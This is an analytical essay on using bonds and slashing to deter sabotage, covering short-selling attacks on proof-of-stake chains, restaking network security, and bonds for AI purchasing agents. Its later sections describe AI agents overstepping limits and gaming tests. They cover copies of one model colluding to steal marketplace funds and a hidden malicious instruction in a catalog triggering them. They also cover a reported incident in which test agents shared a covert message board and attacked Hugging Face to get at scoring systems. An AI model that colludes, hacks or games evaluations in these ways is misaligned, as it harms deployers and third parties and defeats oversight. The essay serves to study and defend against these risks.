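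A saboteur might not have to attack at all. Kroll and colleagues point out that a credible threat could scare people into abandoning the currency. Slashing can't deter this, because someone who only makes threats hasn't signed anything that proves a violation.

### Short sales against proof-of-stake systems

Research on such attacks against staked currencies goes back at least to *Proof-of-stake at stake* (Lee and Kim, 2020). Some forms of sabotage cost far less than the stake that slashing would take. Anyone who controls more than a third of Ethereum's stake can halt its transactions by having their validators stop participating. Ethereum penalizes this slowly because the validators' computers may have failed. Budish calculates that a one-day halt would cost the attacker 0.09% of the honest validators' total stake, and a week's halt 4.68%.

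If honest validators had $33 billion staked, a one-day halt would cost the attacker about $30 million in penalties. If the halt cut the price of ETH by 10%, a $300 million short would cover the penalties. But an attacker who owned the silent stake would hold at least $16.5 billion in ETH, which would also lose 10% of its value. To profit, it would have to short more than $16.5 billion, well above the roughly $9.5 billion of open interest in Ethereum futures in April 2024. A hacker who had taken over other people's validators wouldn't need to offset this loss because the staked ETH would belong to others.

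Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2026), in *Your Loss is My Gain*, study an attack on liquid staking pools, which stake customers' coins and give them tradable tokens in return. They examined six pools over 1,000 days and found that when a pool earned more, its token tended to do better over the next 180 days, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.65.

A rival can reduce a pool's earnings by interfering with how Ethereum chooses who produces blocks. The choice depends on random numbers that validators contribute with their blocks. A validator whose turn comes late in a round can work out how its number would affect a later draw, and skip its block if skipping would give the target fewer turns. Yang and colleagues trained a program to find such strategies by trial and error. When it controlled 20% of all stake, the program reduced the number of blocks produced by another pool of the same size by about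 8.3%.

To profit from this, the attacker borrows the pool's token against ETH, sells it for more ETH, and repeats the process. With Yang and colleagues' settings, 100 ETH supports a short position of about 529 ETH. In simulated attacks on three pools, the attacker made money in 58% to 92% of trials, with an average profit of 0.80 to 5.46 ETH. Staking 100 ETH honestly for 60 days would earn about 0.49 ETH.

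The simulation assumes that the attacker controls a quarter of all stake and that lower earnings cause the token's price to fall, which the correlations don't prove. Someone with billions of dollars staked would have little reason to do this for 5 ETH, and a much larger short would cost more to trade. Still, the attack shows that a bond can fail because the harmful act, skipping one's own turn, isn't slashable. To deter operators from sabotaging their own pools, Yang and colleagues suggest requiring operators to post collateral that they forfeit when they miss blocks.

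### How large a short the markets would bear

In 2013, Kroll and colleagues thought it was impossible to short enough Bitcoin to justify an attack. In a 2024 paper discussed in the blog post *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (2025), Soroush Farokhnia and Amir Goharshady argue that this has changed. They estimate that the hardware for a majority attack costs $6.77 billion, and note that annual trading in Bitcoin derivatives is over a thousand times larger. But trading volume is a poor guide to how much an attacker could short, because the same contracts can change hands many times.

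The post instead compares the short position an attacker would need with open interest. It assumes that the attacker spends about $7.5 billion, wants to make twice that, and causes a 20% fall in price. The attacker would then need a short position of about $83 billion. Over the previous year, open interest had peaked at about $56 billion in Bitcoin options and below $20 billion in CME futures.

This conclusion depends on how far the price is assumed to fall. If it fell by 60%, a $25 billion short would be enough. The post also seems to leave out options on BlackRock's Bitcoin fund. Kaiko's *Measuring Risk in Crypto Options* puts open interest in these options at $53.3 billion on 9 October 2025.

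An attacker would also have to keep the short position open until the attack succeeded. Exchanges let traders short many times what they deposit, but close the position if the price rises too far. According to *Sabotaging Bitcoin*, in nine of the twelve months of 2025, an exchange with a typical limit would have closed a short of ten times the deposit within the month. Put options, which give the buyer the right to sell at a fixed price, avoid this problem because the buyer pays for them in advance. The attacker may also not receive all its winnings, because the losing traders may owe more than they have after a crash. Exchanges can then reduce what they pay the winners, as happened widely in October 2025.

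Wang and colleagues estimate how much cash an attacker could withdraw. They take the smallest of several limits, including how much the exchanges could pay and how large a short the attacker could build before other traders noticed. Using market data from January 2026, they estimate this at $1.02 billion, while the hardware and energy needed to attack Bitcoin would cost $24.1 billion. In 10,000 simulated attacks, other traders typically detected the growing short after 80 minutes and stopped trading, and the attacker never made a profit. The researchers tuned the simulation to the FTX collapse and then tested it partly on the same event, which they acknowledge is a weakness.

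The $1.02 billion is not a safe upper bound because it covers only derivatives on cryptocurrency exchanges. Wang and colleagues allow up to $2.1 billion from CME futures and $3.5 billion from Bitcoin funds, and an attacker could choose the most profitable market or use several. The limits for all five types of market they consider total $7.2 billion, still less than a third of the cost of the attack.

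The comparison looks worse when the attacker is an insider, who already has the machines. *Sabotaging Bitcoin* estimates that an attack by a mining pool with 30% of the computing power would probably cost the pool no more than $425 million in lost income, less than half of $1.02 billion. Any machines the pool owned would also lose value, and people would notice the missing computing power. Bonded validators are insiders too, so the size of their bonds matters more than what an outsider would pay to buy in.

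Wang and colleagues review majority attacks on Ethereum Classic, Bitcoin Gold and Bitcoin SV. The attackers took money from exchanges by double-spending, and none is known to have shorted the coin. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried it, since a saboteur could hold the short on a private exchange under another name.

Identity checks and thin markets hinder a multibillion-dollar short, but a smaller system may need protection against a much smaller bet. Wang and colleagues estimate that building a $15.3 billion short on the CME would take about 26 accounts at $600 million each, whereas a $30 million short would fit in one. They expect a Bitcoin saboteur to make no more than $80 million on decentralized exchanges, but that limit is still eight times the size of a $10 million bond.

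A small blockchain's token has a much thinner market than Bitcoin, which may protect the blockchain. In the earlier example, the attack can't be profitable if the attacker can't find takers for more than $16.7 million in bets. The designer has to recheck how much an attacker could bet whenever an exchange lists a new contract.

Posting the bond in dollars instead of tokens does little to reduce a validator's profit from a crash. A validator that forfeits $10 million in cash loses as much as one that forfeits tokens worth $10 million before the crash, and a $30 million short earns $18 million either way. If nobody slashes the bond, dollars are worse, because a token bond would have lost value in the crash.

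The main advantage of holding bonds in dollars is that it makes bribery more expensive. A validator who expects the token to crash anyway would still lose the full value of a dollar bond, so bribing 100 validators costs $100 million instead of $40 million. Victims can also receive full compensation. General-purpose collateral is also cheap to hold because it keeps earning a market return, and Budish puts the net cost at less than 1% a year.

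### Betting against a deployer

Suppose the purchasing agent's operator has shorted $5 million of shares in the company that hired the agent. The agent cancels an order for a part the company's factory needs, production stops, and the shares fall 3%. The operator makes $150,000, or $140,000 after losing its $10,000 bond, without taking any of the $50,000 in the company's account. Lowering the account balance would not reduce this gain.

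The company can estimate an upper bound on the profit by multiplying the largest short position the operator could build by the largest percentage fall in price the agent could cause. If it estimates a $20 million position and a 10% fall, the bound is $2 million, or 40 times the account balance. The size of the fall depends on what the agent can disrupt, so the company can reduce it by requiring a person to approve cancellations of critical orders.

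A known operator that shorts shares through a broker is easier to trace than an anonymous cryptocurrency trader. Budish notes that short-selling attackers might face prison and heavy fines. But a cancelled order can look like an honest mistake. A contract could instead prohibit the operator from making any bet against the company or its suppliers, with the bond forfeited if such a bet is discovered. This would be easier to enforce because the company would have to prove only that the bet existed, not that the agent cancelled the order on purpose.

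This rule doesn't stop an operator from placing the bet through a friend. An agent with its own brokerage account or cryptocurrency wallet could also make such bets itself, including against a supplier it deals with. The company can deny the agent access to trading accounts, but an agent that can send email could still tell an accomplice when to sell.

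## Gains combined across many systems

So far, each bond has backed a single job. Suppose the purchasing agent's operator now works for 20 companies, each with $50,000 in the account the agent controls, and shows all of them the same $60,000 bond. Each company may conclude that it is safe, because robbing it alone would leave the operator $10,000 worse off. But the agent could empty all 20 accounts in the same minute, and the operator would take $1 million and forfeit the $60,000 only once. Robbing just two companies would leave the operator $40,000 better off.

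### One stake, several services

Some blockchain systems reuse bonds on purpose. A validator that has staked coins to secure one blockchain can pledge the same coins to other services, such as bridges and price oracles, and earn fees from each. Developers call this restaking. It means a new service doesn't have to attract its own capital. The largest restaking system, EigenLayer, is built on Ethereum. *Elastic Restaking Networks* (Bar-Zur and Eyal, 2025) puts the deposits in all such systems at over $20 billion. CoinLab's *Restaking and slashing risks explained* (2026) gives a figure of $6.81 billion for 25 November 2026.

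Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, model the danger. Each validator *v* has a stake σ(*v*). Each service *s* has a profit from corruption π(*s*) and a threshold α(*s*), which is the share of the stake pledged to it that attackers must control. A group of validators can corrupt a set of services if, for every service in the set,

the group's stake pledged to *s* ≥ α(*s*) × all stake pledged to *s*.

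The attack pays if

the sum of π(*s*) over the services > the sum of σ(*v*) over the attackers.

Each stake appears only once in the second sum, no matter how many services its owner betrays. A network is secure if no combination of validators and services meets both conditions.

In Durvasula and Roughgarden's example, attackers need half of a service's stake to corrupt it. Three validators can corrupt four services, gaining 4 units and losing 3. The table shows one arrangement that produces these figures, in which six validators, A to F, have each staked 1 unit.

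| Service | Validators pledged to it | Cost of attacking it alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | B, C, E | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | A, C, F | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | A, B, C | 2 | 1 |

Any two of a service's three validators can corrupt it, but they would lose 2 units to gain 1, so every service appears to have twice the protection it needs. However, validators A, B and C include a majority at each of the four services. If they attack all four at once, they gain 4 units and lose 3, for a profit of 1 unit.

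Such groups are hard to find in a large network. With 30 services, there are over a billion possible sets of targets. Durvasula and Roughgarden note that checking whether a network is secure is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. Bar-Zur and Eyal prove that the problem is just as hard when validators can pledge only part of their stake to a service.

EigenLayer's designers proposed a quick test that takes the stake each service would need on its own, π(*s*)/α(*s*), and divides it among the service's validators in proportion to their stakes. The network passes if no validator's shares add up to more than its stake. In the table, each service needs 2 units, or two-thirds of a unit from each of its validators. Validator A serves three services and would have to supply 2 units, but it has only 1, so the network fails the test.

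Every network that passes the quick test is secure, but some secure networks fail it. Mamageishvili and Sudakov (2026), in *The Cost of Secure Restaking vs. Proof-of-Stake*, show that any network that passes could divide its stakes into separate bonds for each service without adding money. The test therefore approves only networks that save nothing by sharing stakes across services.

### A buffer against sudden losses

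A small loss of stake can make a secure network profitable to attack. Suppose corrupting a service is worth $1 million, and its two validators have staked $10,000 and $990,000. If an attack needs both validators, they would lose exactly what they gained. But if a software error destroys the smaller stake, the remaining validator can corrupt the service alone, gaining $1 million and losing $990,000. If it does, an accident that destroyed 1% of the stake will have led to the loss of all of it.

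Durvasula and Roughgarden therefore add a buffer γ. Any group able to corrupt a set of services must have a total stake of at least (1 + γ) times the profit. If an accident then destroys a share ψ of all the stake in the network, the total share lost, including stakes forfeited in later attacks, is less than

(1 + 1/γ) × ψ.

With a 10% buffer, a sudden loss of 0.1% can't grow beyond 1.1%. With a 1% buffer, it could grow to about 10%.

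To prove the bound, let D be the stake destroyed, X the stake of the validators who attack afterwards, and P their profit from corruption. The attack is profitable, so P > X. Before D was destroyed, the owners of D and X could have corrupted the same services together, so the buffer guarantees that (1 + γ) × P ≤ X + D. Together these give (1 + γ) × X < X + D, so X < D/γ. If one attack makes another possible, the whole chain counts as a single larger attack, so the bound still holds.

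The same inequalities limit P to less than D/γ. If an accident destroys $1 million of stake in a network with a 10% buffer, attackers who exploit it can take less than $10 million. Durvasula and Roughgarden also prove that their bound on the total loss is the best possible, because the losses in some networks come arbitrarily close to it.

### Why ample stake may not protect a service

This bound covers the whole network, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular service will be a victim. In another of Durvasula and Roughgarden's examples, three validators, A, B and C, have staked 1 unit each. Each pair secures one service worth 1 unit, and an attack on a service needs both of its validators. The service secured by A and B therefore has 2 units of stake protecting 1 unit of value.

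Then C loses its stake because of a problem elsewhere. This leaves A as the only validator of one service that C helped secure, and B as the only validator of the other. Together, A and B can corrupt all three services, gaining 3 units and losing 2. The prizes from C's two former services cover their loss, so whatever they take from the third is profit. They can profitably attack that third service even though it had twice the stake it needed and neither of its validators had lost anything.

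Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that a group of services can't rule out such an attack by examining only itself and its own validators, because a lucrative target elsewhere could finance an attack on the group. They acknowledge that the proof relies on contrived attacks, in which the attackers include partners who add more to the cost than to the profit. If attackers avoid such partners, a group can protect itself, but only by counting just the stake pledged exclusively to it and assuming that all its other validators might join an attack.

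### How much sharing saves

Mamageishvili and Sudakov point out that the stakes in any secure network must add up to at least the sum of all the profits, because otherwise all the validators could attack everything together and gain more than they lose. Sharing stakes can't lower this minimum, and it can save money only where an attack needs several validators to agree.

In their example, two services are worth 1 and 3 units, and validators A and B have staked 2 units each. A secures both services, and B secures only the larger one, where an attack needs more than half the stake. Neither can corrupt the larger service alone, and if they attack both together, they gain 4 units and lose 4. If the bonds are separate, A has to set aside 1 unit for the smaller service, which leaves 1 unit against B's 2 at the larger one. B can then corrupt the larger service alone, gaining 3 units and losing 2.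 Preventing this takes another unit from A, so separate bonds require 5 units instead of 4.

Mamageishvili and Sudakov prove that the extra stake can grow with the square root of the number of validators, but for the usual thresholds, between a quarter and a half, it is at most two to four times the original stake.

Pooling bonds that were safe separately can also make an attack profitable. Suppose three validators secure three services worth $1 million each, and attacking a service takes more than a sixth of its stake. Each validator is the main one at a different service, with a $1 million bond there and $100,000 at each of the other two. At each service, the two smaller validators together hold a sixth of the stake, which is too little to attack, and the main validator would lose as much as it gained. If they pool their bonds, each validator has $1.2 million backing all three services,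 which is a third of the stake at each. Any one of them can then take $3 million alone and lose only its $1.2 million bond.

Bar-Zur and Eyal propose partial reuse of stakes. A validator with $10,000 might pledge $6,000 to each of two services. If one service slashes its $6,000, the remaining $4,000 backs the other. Betraying both therefore costs the validator $10,000 rather than $12,000. Bar-Zur and Eyal tested small networks with 10 to 12 validators and an equal number of services. When the attack threshold corresponded to a whole number of validators, reusing stakes didn't reduce the total stake needed to deter an attack.

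Partial reuse of stake often made networks more robust against services that slash stakes unjustly and against outsiders who subsidize attackers, as a saboteur with a short position might. One faulty service can destroy the stake that protects all the others if stake is fully reused, but without any reuse, a service that loses its stake can't draw on anyone else's.

EigenLayer has moved to separate bonds. Eigen Labs' *Introducing the EigenLayer Security Model* explains that under the original design, any service could slash an operator's whole stake, so the amount left for the other services was uncertain, and a committee had to be able to veto penalties. When EigenLayer enabled slashing in April 2025, it allowed only one of its services to slash any given part of a stake. An operator with 100 ETH that allocates 10 to one service has 90 left for the rest. Mamageishvili and Sudakov observe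 that this eliminates the savings from sharing. Coins that also secure Ethereum are still shared, since they serve as a bond for both Ethereum and an EigenLayer service.

Services can still count an operator's total stake when they weigh its vote. In Eigen Labs' example, an attacker therefore needs 301 ETH to outvote the honest operators but can lose only 30.1 ETH. Bar-Zur and Eyal object that an attacker can borrow the rest.

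### Profits that the model takes as given

All these results assume correct figures for the profit from corrupting each service. Durvasula and Roughgarden take those figures as given and call estimating them an open research problem. If the figure for one service is too low, the buffer may not exist, in which case the limit on losses no longer holds.

The model also adds the profits together, although defecting in two jobs at once can earn more than the sum of defecting in each alone. Suppose the purchasing agent can order goods from an account holding $50,000, but the company pays suppliers only after an outside firm confirms delivery. If that firm uses the same agent, the agent can place a fake order and then confirm its delivery. It could steal the whole $50,000 this way, although it couldn't steal anything through either job alone.

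The model can also overstate the cost of an attack, because it treats everything the attackers have staked as lost. Chitra, Penna and Schneider (2025), in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, describe an attacker who has 200 ETH but needs only 100 for an attack. By splitting the stake between two names, the attacker can use one to attack and keep the other 100 ETH safe. They prove that no single slashing rule can remove the advantage of splitting both when one name attacks and when several do. A designer should therefore count only the stake that an attack has to use.

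### An AI agent with many clients

When a single operator controls the agent, the operator can betray its clients without anyone else's agreement, so a shared bond has to exceed the total the agent could take from all of them. For the 20 companies, that total is $1 million, so sharing one bond saves the operator nothing compared with posting 20 separate ones.

Separate bonds make this requirement easier to check. If each company holds its own $60,000 bond, it only has to compare the bond with its own $50,000 account. Any combination of thefts then loses money, because the operator forfeits $60,000 for each $50,000 it steals. This works as long as no company can claim another's bond and the jobs don't combine as they did in the delivery example.

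Twenty bonds of $60,000 tie up $1.2 million. If capital costs 10% a year, separate bonds cost $6,000 a year per company, while a single $60,000 bond shared by all twenty costs $300 each. An operator that earns a 2% fee on $50,000 of monthly purchases makes $12,000 a year from each company, so separate bonds would use up half its fees. Operators therefore have a strong reason to use one bond for all their clients, and clients who choose the lowest fee will encourage them to.

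Sharing capital also leaves less to compensate victims. Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío (2026), in *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking*, point out that if one unit of capital backs three promises and all three fail, there are three units of claims against it. In their simulation where failures were most closely linked, loosening the limit on reuse multiplied rewards by 2.47 and the average claim in the worst 1% of cases by 3.77.

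A bond can safely serve many jobs in turn if something keeps count of the promises outstanding. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, built a system that compensates people for damage done by AI agents, such as deleted database records. It permits a new action only if

bond ≥ payouts that earlier actions might still require + the maximum payout for the new action.

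In simulations, a bond of ten times the maximum payout covered eight failures at once but not sixteen. But as the researchers increased the bond from half the maximum payout, the share of it in use fell from 67% to 3%.

The system doesn't cover irreversible transfers or leaked data, which are what a thief would want. To deter theft, the rule would have to count the most the agent could gain from each job rather than the most the bond would pay out. It would also have to include every client, but a smart contract can't count promises the operator makes elsewhere.

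No single client can do this count either. Restaking pledges are public, so the difficulty there is mostly computational, but contracts with an AI operator are usually private. Each company knows the size of the bond and its own balance, but not how many others rely on the same bond or how much their accounts hold. The operator knows both, but has a reason to understate them. It may also have other clients under another name, and copies of the same model run by other operators might defect at the same time.

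A client that the 20 companies have never heard of can put them all at risk. If it gives the agent access to a $5 million account, the operator can profit from robbing that account alone, even after forfeiting the $60,000 bond. Once the bond is lost, robbing the 20 companies as well costs the operator nothing more. A company that can't verify the operator's other commitments should count only the part of the bond pledged exclusively to it.

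## Many copies of one model defecting together

Separate bonds protected the 20 companies because each bond exceeded what the operator could take from that company. Such bonds can fail when many agents, each with its own bond, can together take something that none could take alone. Copies of the same AI model may be especially likely to defect together, because whatever leads one copy to defect may also lead the others to.

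Suppose an online marketplace holds $50 million of buyers' money. Each of its 3,000 members uses a copy of the purchasing agent. Many operators run these copies, and they post a $1,000 bond for each one. A copy acting alone can take $200 by padding an order. But the copies also vote on the marketplace's payment rules, and 2,000 votes are enough to send all the money elsewhere.

| Copies that defect | Bonds forfeited | Gain | Net result |
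|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $200 | −$800 |
| 1,000 | $1 million | $200,000 | −$800,000 |
| 1,999 | $1,999,000 | $399,800 | −$1,599,200 |
| 2,000 | $2 million | $50 million | +$48 million |

The total bond grows in proportion to the number of copies, but the gain jumps when the 2,000th copy defects. An auditor who tested one copy, or even 1,000, would conclude that the bonds were five times as large as necessary, yet with 2,000 copies they cover only 4% of the gain. To make the theft unprofitable for any 2,000 copies, each bond must exceed $50 million/2,000 = $25,000, which is the same calculation as for a bridge's signatures. At $25,000 each, the bonds for 3,000 copies total $75 million.

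A smaller bond can still work if each copy doubts that enough others will join. With an equal split, a copy that joins makes $24,000 if the vote succeeds and loses $800 if it fails. If *p* is the chance of success, joining pays when

$24,000 × *p* > $800 × (1 − *p*),

which means *p* > 3.2%. The $1,000 bond therefore works only while the copies think success is very unlikely.

The copies need not split the gain equally. *Slack and Budget Breaking in Threshold Team Production* (2026) analyzes jobs that need a minimum number of contributions, where a group can profit by withholding its contributions. It puts an upper bound on the total value the group could share and assumes that members can divide it freely. Under that assumption, copies with larger bonds can receive larger shares, so the designer has to compare the $50 million with the sum of the 2,000 smallest bonds.

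### Disposition, trigger and communication

Suppose a copy votes for the theft 12% of the time in tests. If the copies decide independently, about 360 of the 3,000 will vote for it, and the chance of reaching 2,000 votes is practically zero. The calculation fails if something makes the copies act together, and the remedy depends on the cause.

The copies may share a disposition and so reach the same decision without any contact. The 12% could then mean that the model favors the theft in 12% of situations, and every copy votes for it in those situations. The expected loss would be $6 million, although tests on single copies would still give 12%. The designer should assume that all the copies will join and base the bonds on the joint gain. If the copies do take the bond into account, it should then deter all of them at once.

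A shared trigger, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a catalog that every copy reads, can make copies that would otherwise behave differently act the same way. Like a bridge's hacker, whoever planted the instruction has no bond to lose, so larger bonds don't deter the theft. They can still compensate the buyers. If all 3,000 copies vote for the theft and forfeit their bonds, each bond has to be at least $16,667 to repay the $50 million.

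Copies that can communicate can count their supporters before any of them votes, which removes the doubt that made a small bond effective. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) argues that a validator risks its stake if it looks for partners by publicly signing two conflicting blocks, but if it can find them at no risk, there is no offense to slash until the coalition exists. A bond that an agent forfeits only for a fraudulent vote has the same weakness. The contract could also prohibit agents from soliciting partners, and their messages would be evidence, but copies that merely reason alike would leave no such evidence.

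### How often models make the same mistakes

Most of the evidence on shared dispositions concerns wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of 12,032 questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

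A hiring simulation in the same paper shows how misleading it can be to assume independence. Each of 20 firms uses a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of that must reflect agreement about who is poorly qualified, but a designer who multiplied the individual probabilities would still have underestimated the share by a factor of about 60.

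Those results cover wrong answers by different models, not thefts by copies of one model. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether one model's errors on different questions tend to occur together. Ali found no detectable pattern when answers were drawn independently, but did find one when all the questions in a run shared the same prompt examples or the same random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices. This suggests that shared inputs can link outcomes that would otherwise vary separately. Independent runs aren't necessarily safe, though, because if a model favors a theft 99% of the time, nearly all of its copies will vote for it even without such a link.

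A designer could test for joint defection directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) runs two models five times each on a question and compares all 25 pairings. It counts how often both models give the same wrong answer among the pairings in which at least one is wrong. The same method would work with opportunities to steal in place of questions. If copies defect 12% of the time independently, both will defect in 6.4% of the pairings in which at least one does, compared with 100% if they always act alike.

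### Whether copies can coordinate

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied coordination without communication. They had 13 models play about 53,000 one-round games and told each player only that the others were running the same model. They instructed each player to maximize its own reward. A score of 0 meant that the copies did as well as uncoordinated players in equilibrium, and 1 meant the best possible joint result.

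In two-player games, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 on five of the seven types of game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 on four types and between 0.47 and 0.60 on the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so a positive score means that copies gave up individual gains for a better joint result. A group of defectors would have to do the same.

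Groups of four to six copies did much worse. Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the 11 smaller models in groups because of the cost, and most scored below 0 in most types of game. The exception was the game most like the marketplace vote, which paid out only if enough players chose the right action. When players had two actions to choose from, all 11 models scored between 0.06 and 0.59. With three, the scores fell to between −0.02 and 0.24.

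Copies generally did well when they all had to do the same thing and badly when they had to take different roles. One explanation for their success at matching is the focal point, an idea that *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the economist Thomas Schelling. People who can't communicate often choose whichever option stands out, and two copies of a model are likely to choose the same option for this reason. A theft that needs only identical votes is therefore easier to coordinate than one that requires copies to divide the work. But this evidence comes from six small models and may not hold for 2,000 copies of a strong one.

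Other experiments let agents communicate or learn from repeated rounds, and must define collusion. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) judges it by the resulting gains and losses, regardless of what the agents intended. *Colosseum* (2026) gives agents a secret channel and examines both their messages and their actions. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) counts two agents as colluding once both have twice approved results that neither could fully check, and studies cases where this happened within ten rewarded rounds. A bond contract should likewise define violations by actions and results, because the marketplace can count votes but may never be able to prove that the agents had a plan.

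### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Three outside researchers carried out the investigation and spent six days at OpenAI.

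The agents' shared disposition, shared trigger and ability to communicate all contributed to the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, which gave them a common reason to look for ways to cheat. The message board let them divide up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Copies in Sinishaw and colleagues' experiments had struggled to divide up work without contact.

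METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported an initial success. This shows how quickly a group can join an attack once its members know that it works, but these agents were already cooperating against the rules, so the 90% doesn't show how copies in general would behave.

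Money was not among the motives METR identified. An AI-assisted review of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 joined to get information about how the test was scored or access to the scoring system, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 to help other agents. METR did not check these classifications in detail and warns that the AI agents it used for analysis made errors.

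The attack also shows why a penalty on each copy may be a weak deterrent. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that others could learn from. Coordinators recruited agents that had little computing budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves. Such an agent has little to lose from a penalty, like an operator that has already forfeited its bond.

METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A test of single agents would therefore have understated what the group could do. But the agents also duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and sometimes impersonated each other by mistake. By the end of the period METR examined, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scoring system.

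### AgentCity's bond formula

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a bond formula that accounts for collusion. AgentCity is a design for an economy in which AI agents with different owners work under smart contracts. For some tasks, several agents do the same work, and the system accepts a result if enough of them agree.

In slightly simplified notation, the bond B must satisfy

B > G / (*q* × *f*),

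which adds one term to the earlier rule that a bond must exceed the gain G divided by the chance of detection *q*. The new term, *f*, is the fraction of the bond that the system seizes. The value of *q* is an average over the number of colluders *c* among the *k* agents doing the task:

*q* = the sum over *c* of Pr(*c*) × D(*c*).

Pr(*c*) is the chance that exactly *c* agents collude. If each is willing with probability *w*, independently of the others, then

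Pr(*c*) = (number of ways to choose *c* agents from *k*) × *w*^*c* × (1 − *w*)^(*k* − *c*).

D(*c*) is the chance of catching them. Each honest agent notices a manipulated result with probability *d*, so

D(*c*) = 1 − (1 − *d*)^(*k* − *c*)

as long as the honest agents have enough votes to decide the outcome. If they don't, D(*c*) is zero.

Ruan and Zhang's main example has three agents, two of which must agree, with *w* = 0.12 and *d* = 0.5.

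| Colluders | Probability | Chance of detection | Contribution to *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 87.5% | 59.6% |
| One | 27.9% | 75% | 20.9% |
| Two | 3.8% | None | None |
| Three | 0.2% | None | None |

The total is 80.5%. If the gain is $100,000 and the system seizes 33% of the bond, each agent's bond must exceed about $376,000. Seizing the whole bond would reduce the requirement to about $124,000.

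The 12% is an assumption. Ruan and Zhang suppose that 90% of agents would collude if joining were free, and that a registration deposit of 1,000 units (about $2.50 in their prototype) reduces this to 0.90 × e^(−1,000/500), or about 12%. They acknowledge having no data for these values and plan to calibrate them from observed defections. If the 500 in the formula were 1,000, the share of willing agents would be 33%, and the bond would have to rise to about $509,000.

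The assumption that agents decide independently matters more. The average gives most of its weight to the case with no colluders, but that case can't occur if the defector is one of the three agents. The defector succeeds without risk if at least one of the other two joins. Otherwise the chance of detection is 75%. The table uses Ruan and Zhang's other figures and varies the chance that the defector finds a partner.

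| Chance that at least one other agent joins | Chance of detection | Bond needed |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (independent, 12% each) | 58% | $522,000 |
| 50% | 37.5% | $808,000 |
| 90% | 7.5% | $4.04 million |
| 100% | 0% | No bond is large enough |

If the three agents are copies that always act alike, they approve one another's manipulated results, and no bond deters them. Going from three agents to seven reduces the bond to about $310,000 under Ruan and Zhang's formula, but seven identical copies would control the vote just as three would.

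Ruan and Zhang examine correlation among the honest agents, and find that the required bond rises to about $631,000 if these agents always notice or miss the same things. They don't examine correlation in the willingness to collude. Among other remedies, they propose using models from different companies. This should reduce both kinds of correlation, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it won't eliminate them. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all got the same six of 46 difficult questions wrong, although the sample is too small to show much on its own.

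### Reasons to expect less joint defection

Copies in real use face more varied situations than copies in a test. The marketplace's agents buy different goods for different employers and follow different instructions, so a situation that tempts one to defect may never arise for another. In the July incident, the agents on the message board were at most about 6% of those launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. The rest may never have found the board.

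A plan that needs 2,000 participants is also easy to expose. If each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of reporting the plan, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86%. But this safeguard also depends on independence, because copies that share a reluctance to report will all stay silent. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. At least one agent refused to take part in the attack.

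These differences make joint defection less likely, but they don't reduce the profit from it. A designer who wants an upper bound on that profit should still count the full $50 million unless something prevents 2,000 copies from voting the same way.

If one deployer runs all the copies, nobody needs to estimate how likely they are to collude, because the marketplace can charge the deployer for whatever the copies take together. The deployer's bond therefore has to exceed $50 million. This is cheaper than 3,000 separate bonds of $25,000, because any joint theft forfeits the whole bond, even if only 2,000 copies take part. If capital costs 10% a year, the single bond costs $5 million a year and the separate bonds cost $7.5 million.

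### Who should post the bond

A copy has no money except what someone gives it, and its owner can delete it and start another. Ruan and Zhang therefore record a human owner for every agent and make that person bear the penalties. To cover threshold gains, the marketplace also has to count all of an owner's copies together. An owner can evade this by registering copies under other people's names, which is one argument for placing limits on a model rather than on an identity.

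Ownership gives less protection when it is spread out. If 300 operators run ten copies each, no operator controls enough votes to steal the money. Bonds of $25,000 per copy would still make a conspiracy among operators unprofitable. But if the copies act together because of a shared disposition and send the money to a stranger, each operator loses $250,000 in bonds for a theft it neither planned nor profited from.

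The developer that trained the model is better placed to change a disposition that all the copies share, while each operator controls its own agents' permissions and some of what they read. It would therefore make sense for the developer to put up money to cover faults in the model and for operators to cover the rest. But after a theft, each side could blame the other, as LayerZero and Kelp did. The marketplace can avoid waiting for that dispute to be settled by taking the operators' bonds whatever the cause and leaving them to recover the money from the developer.

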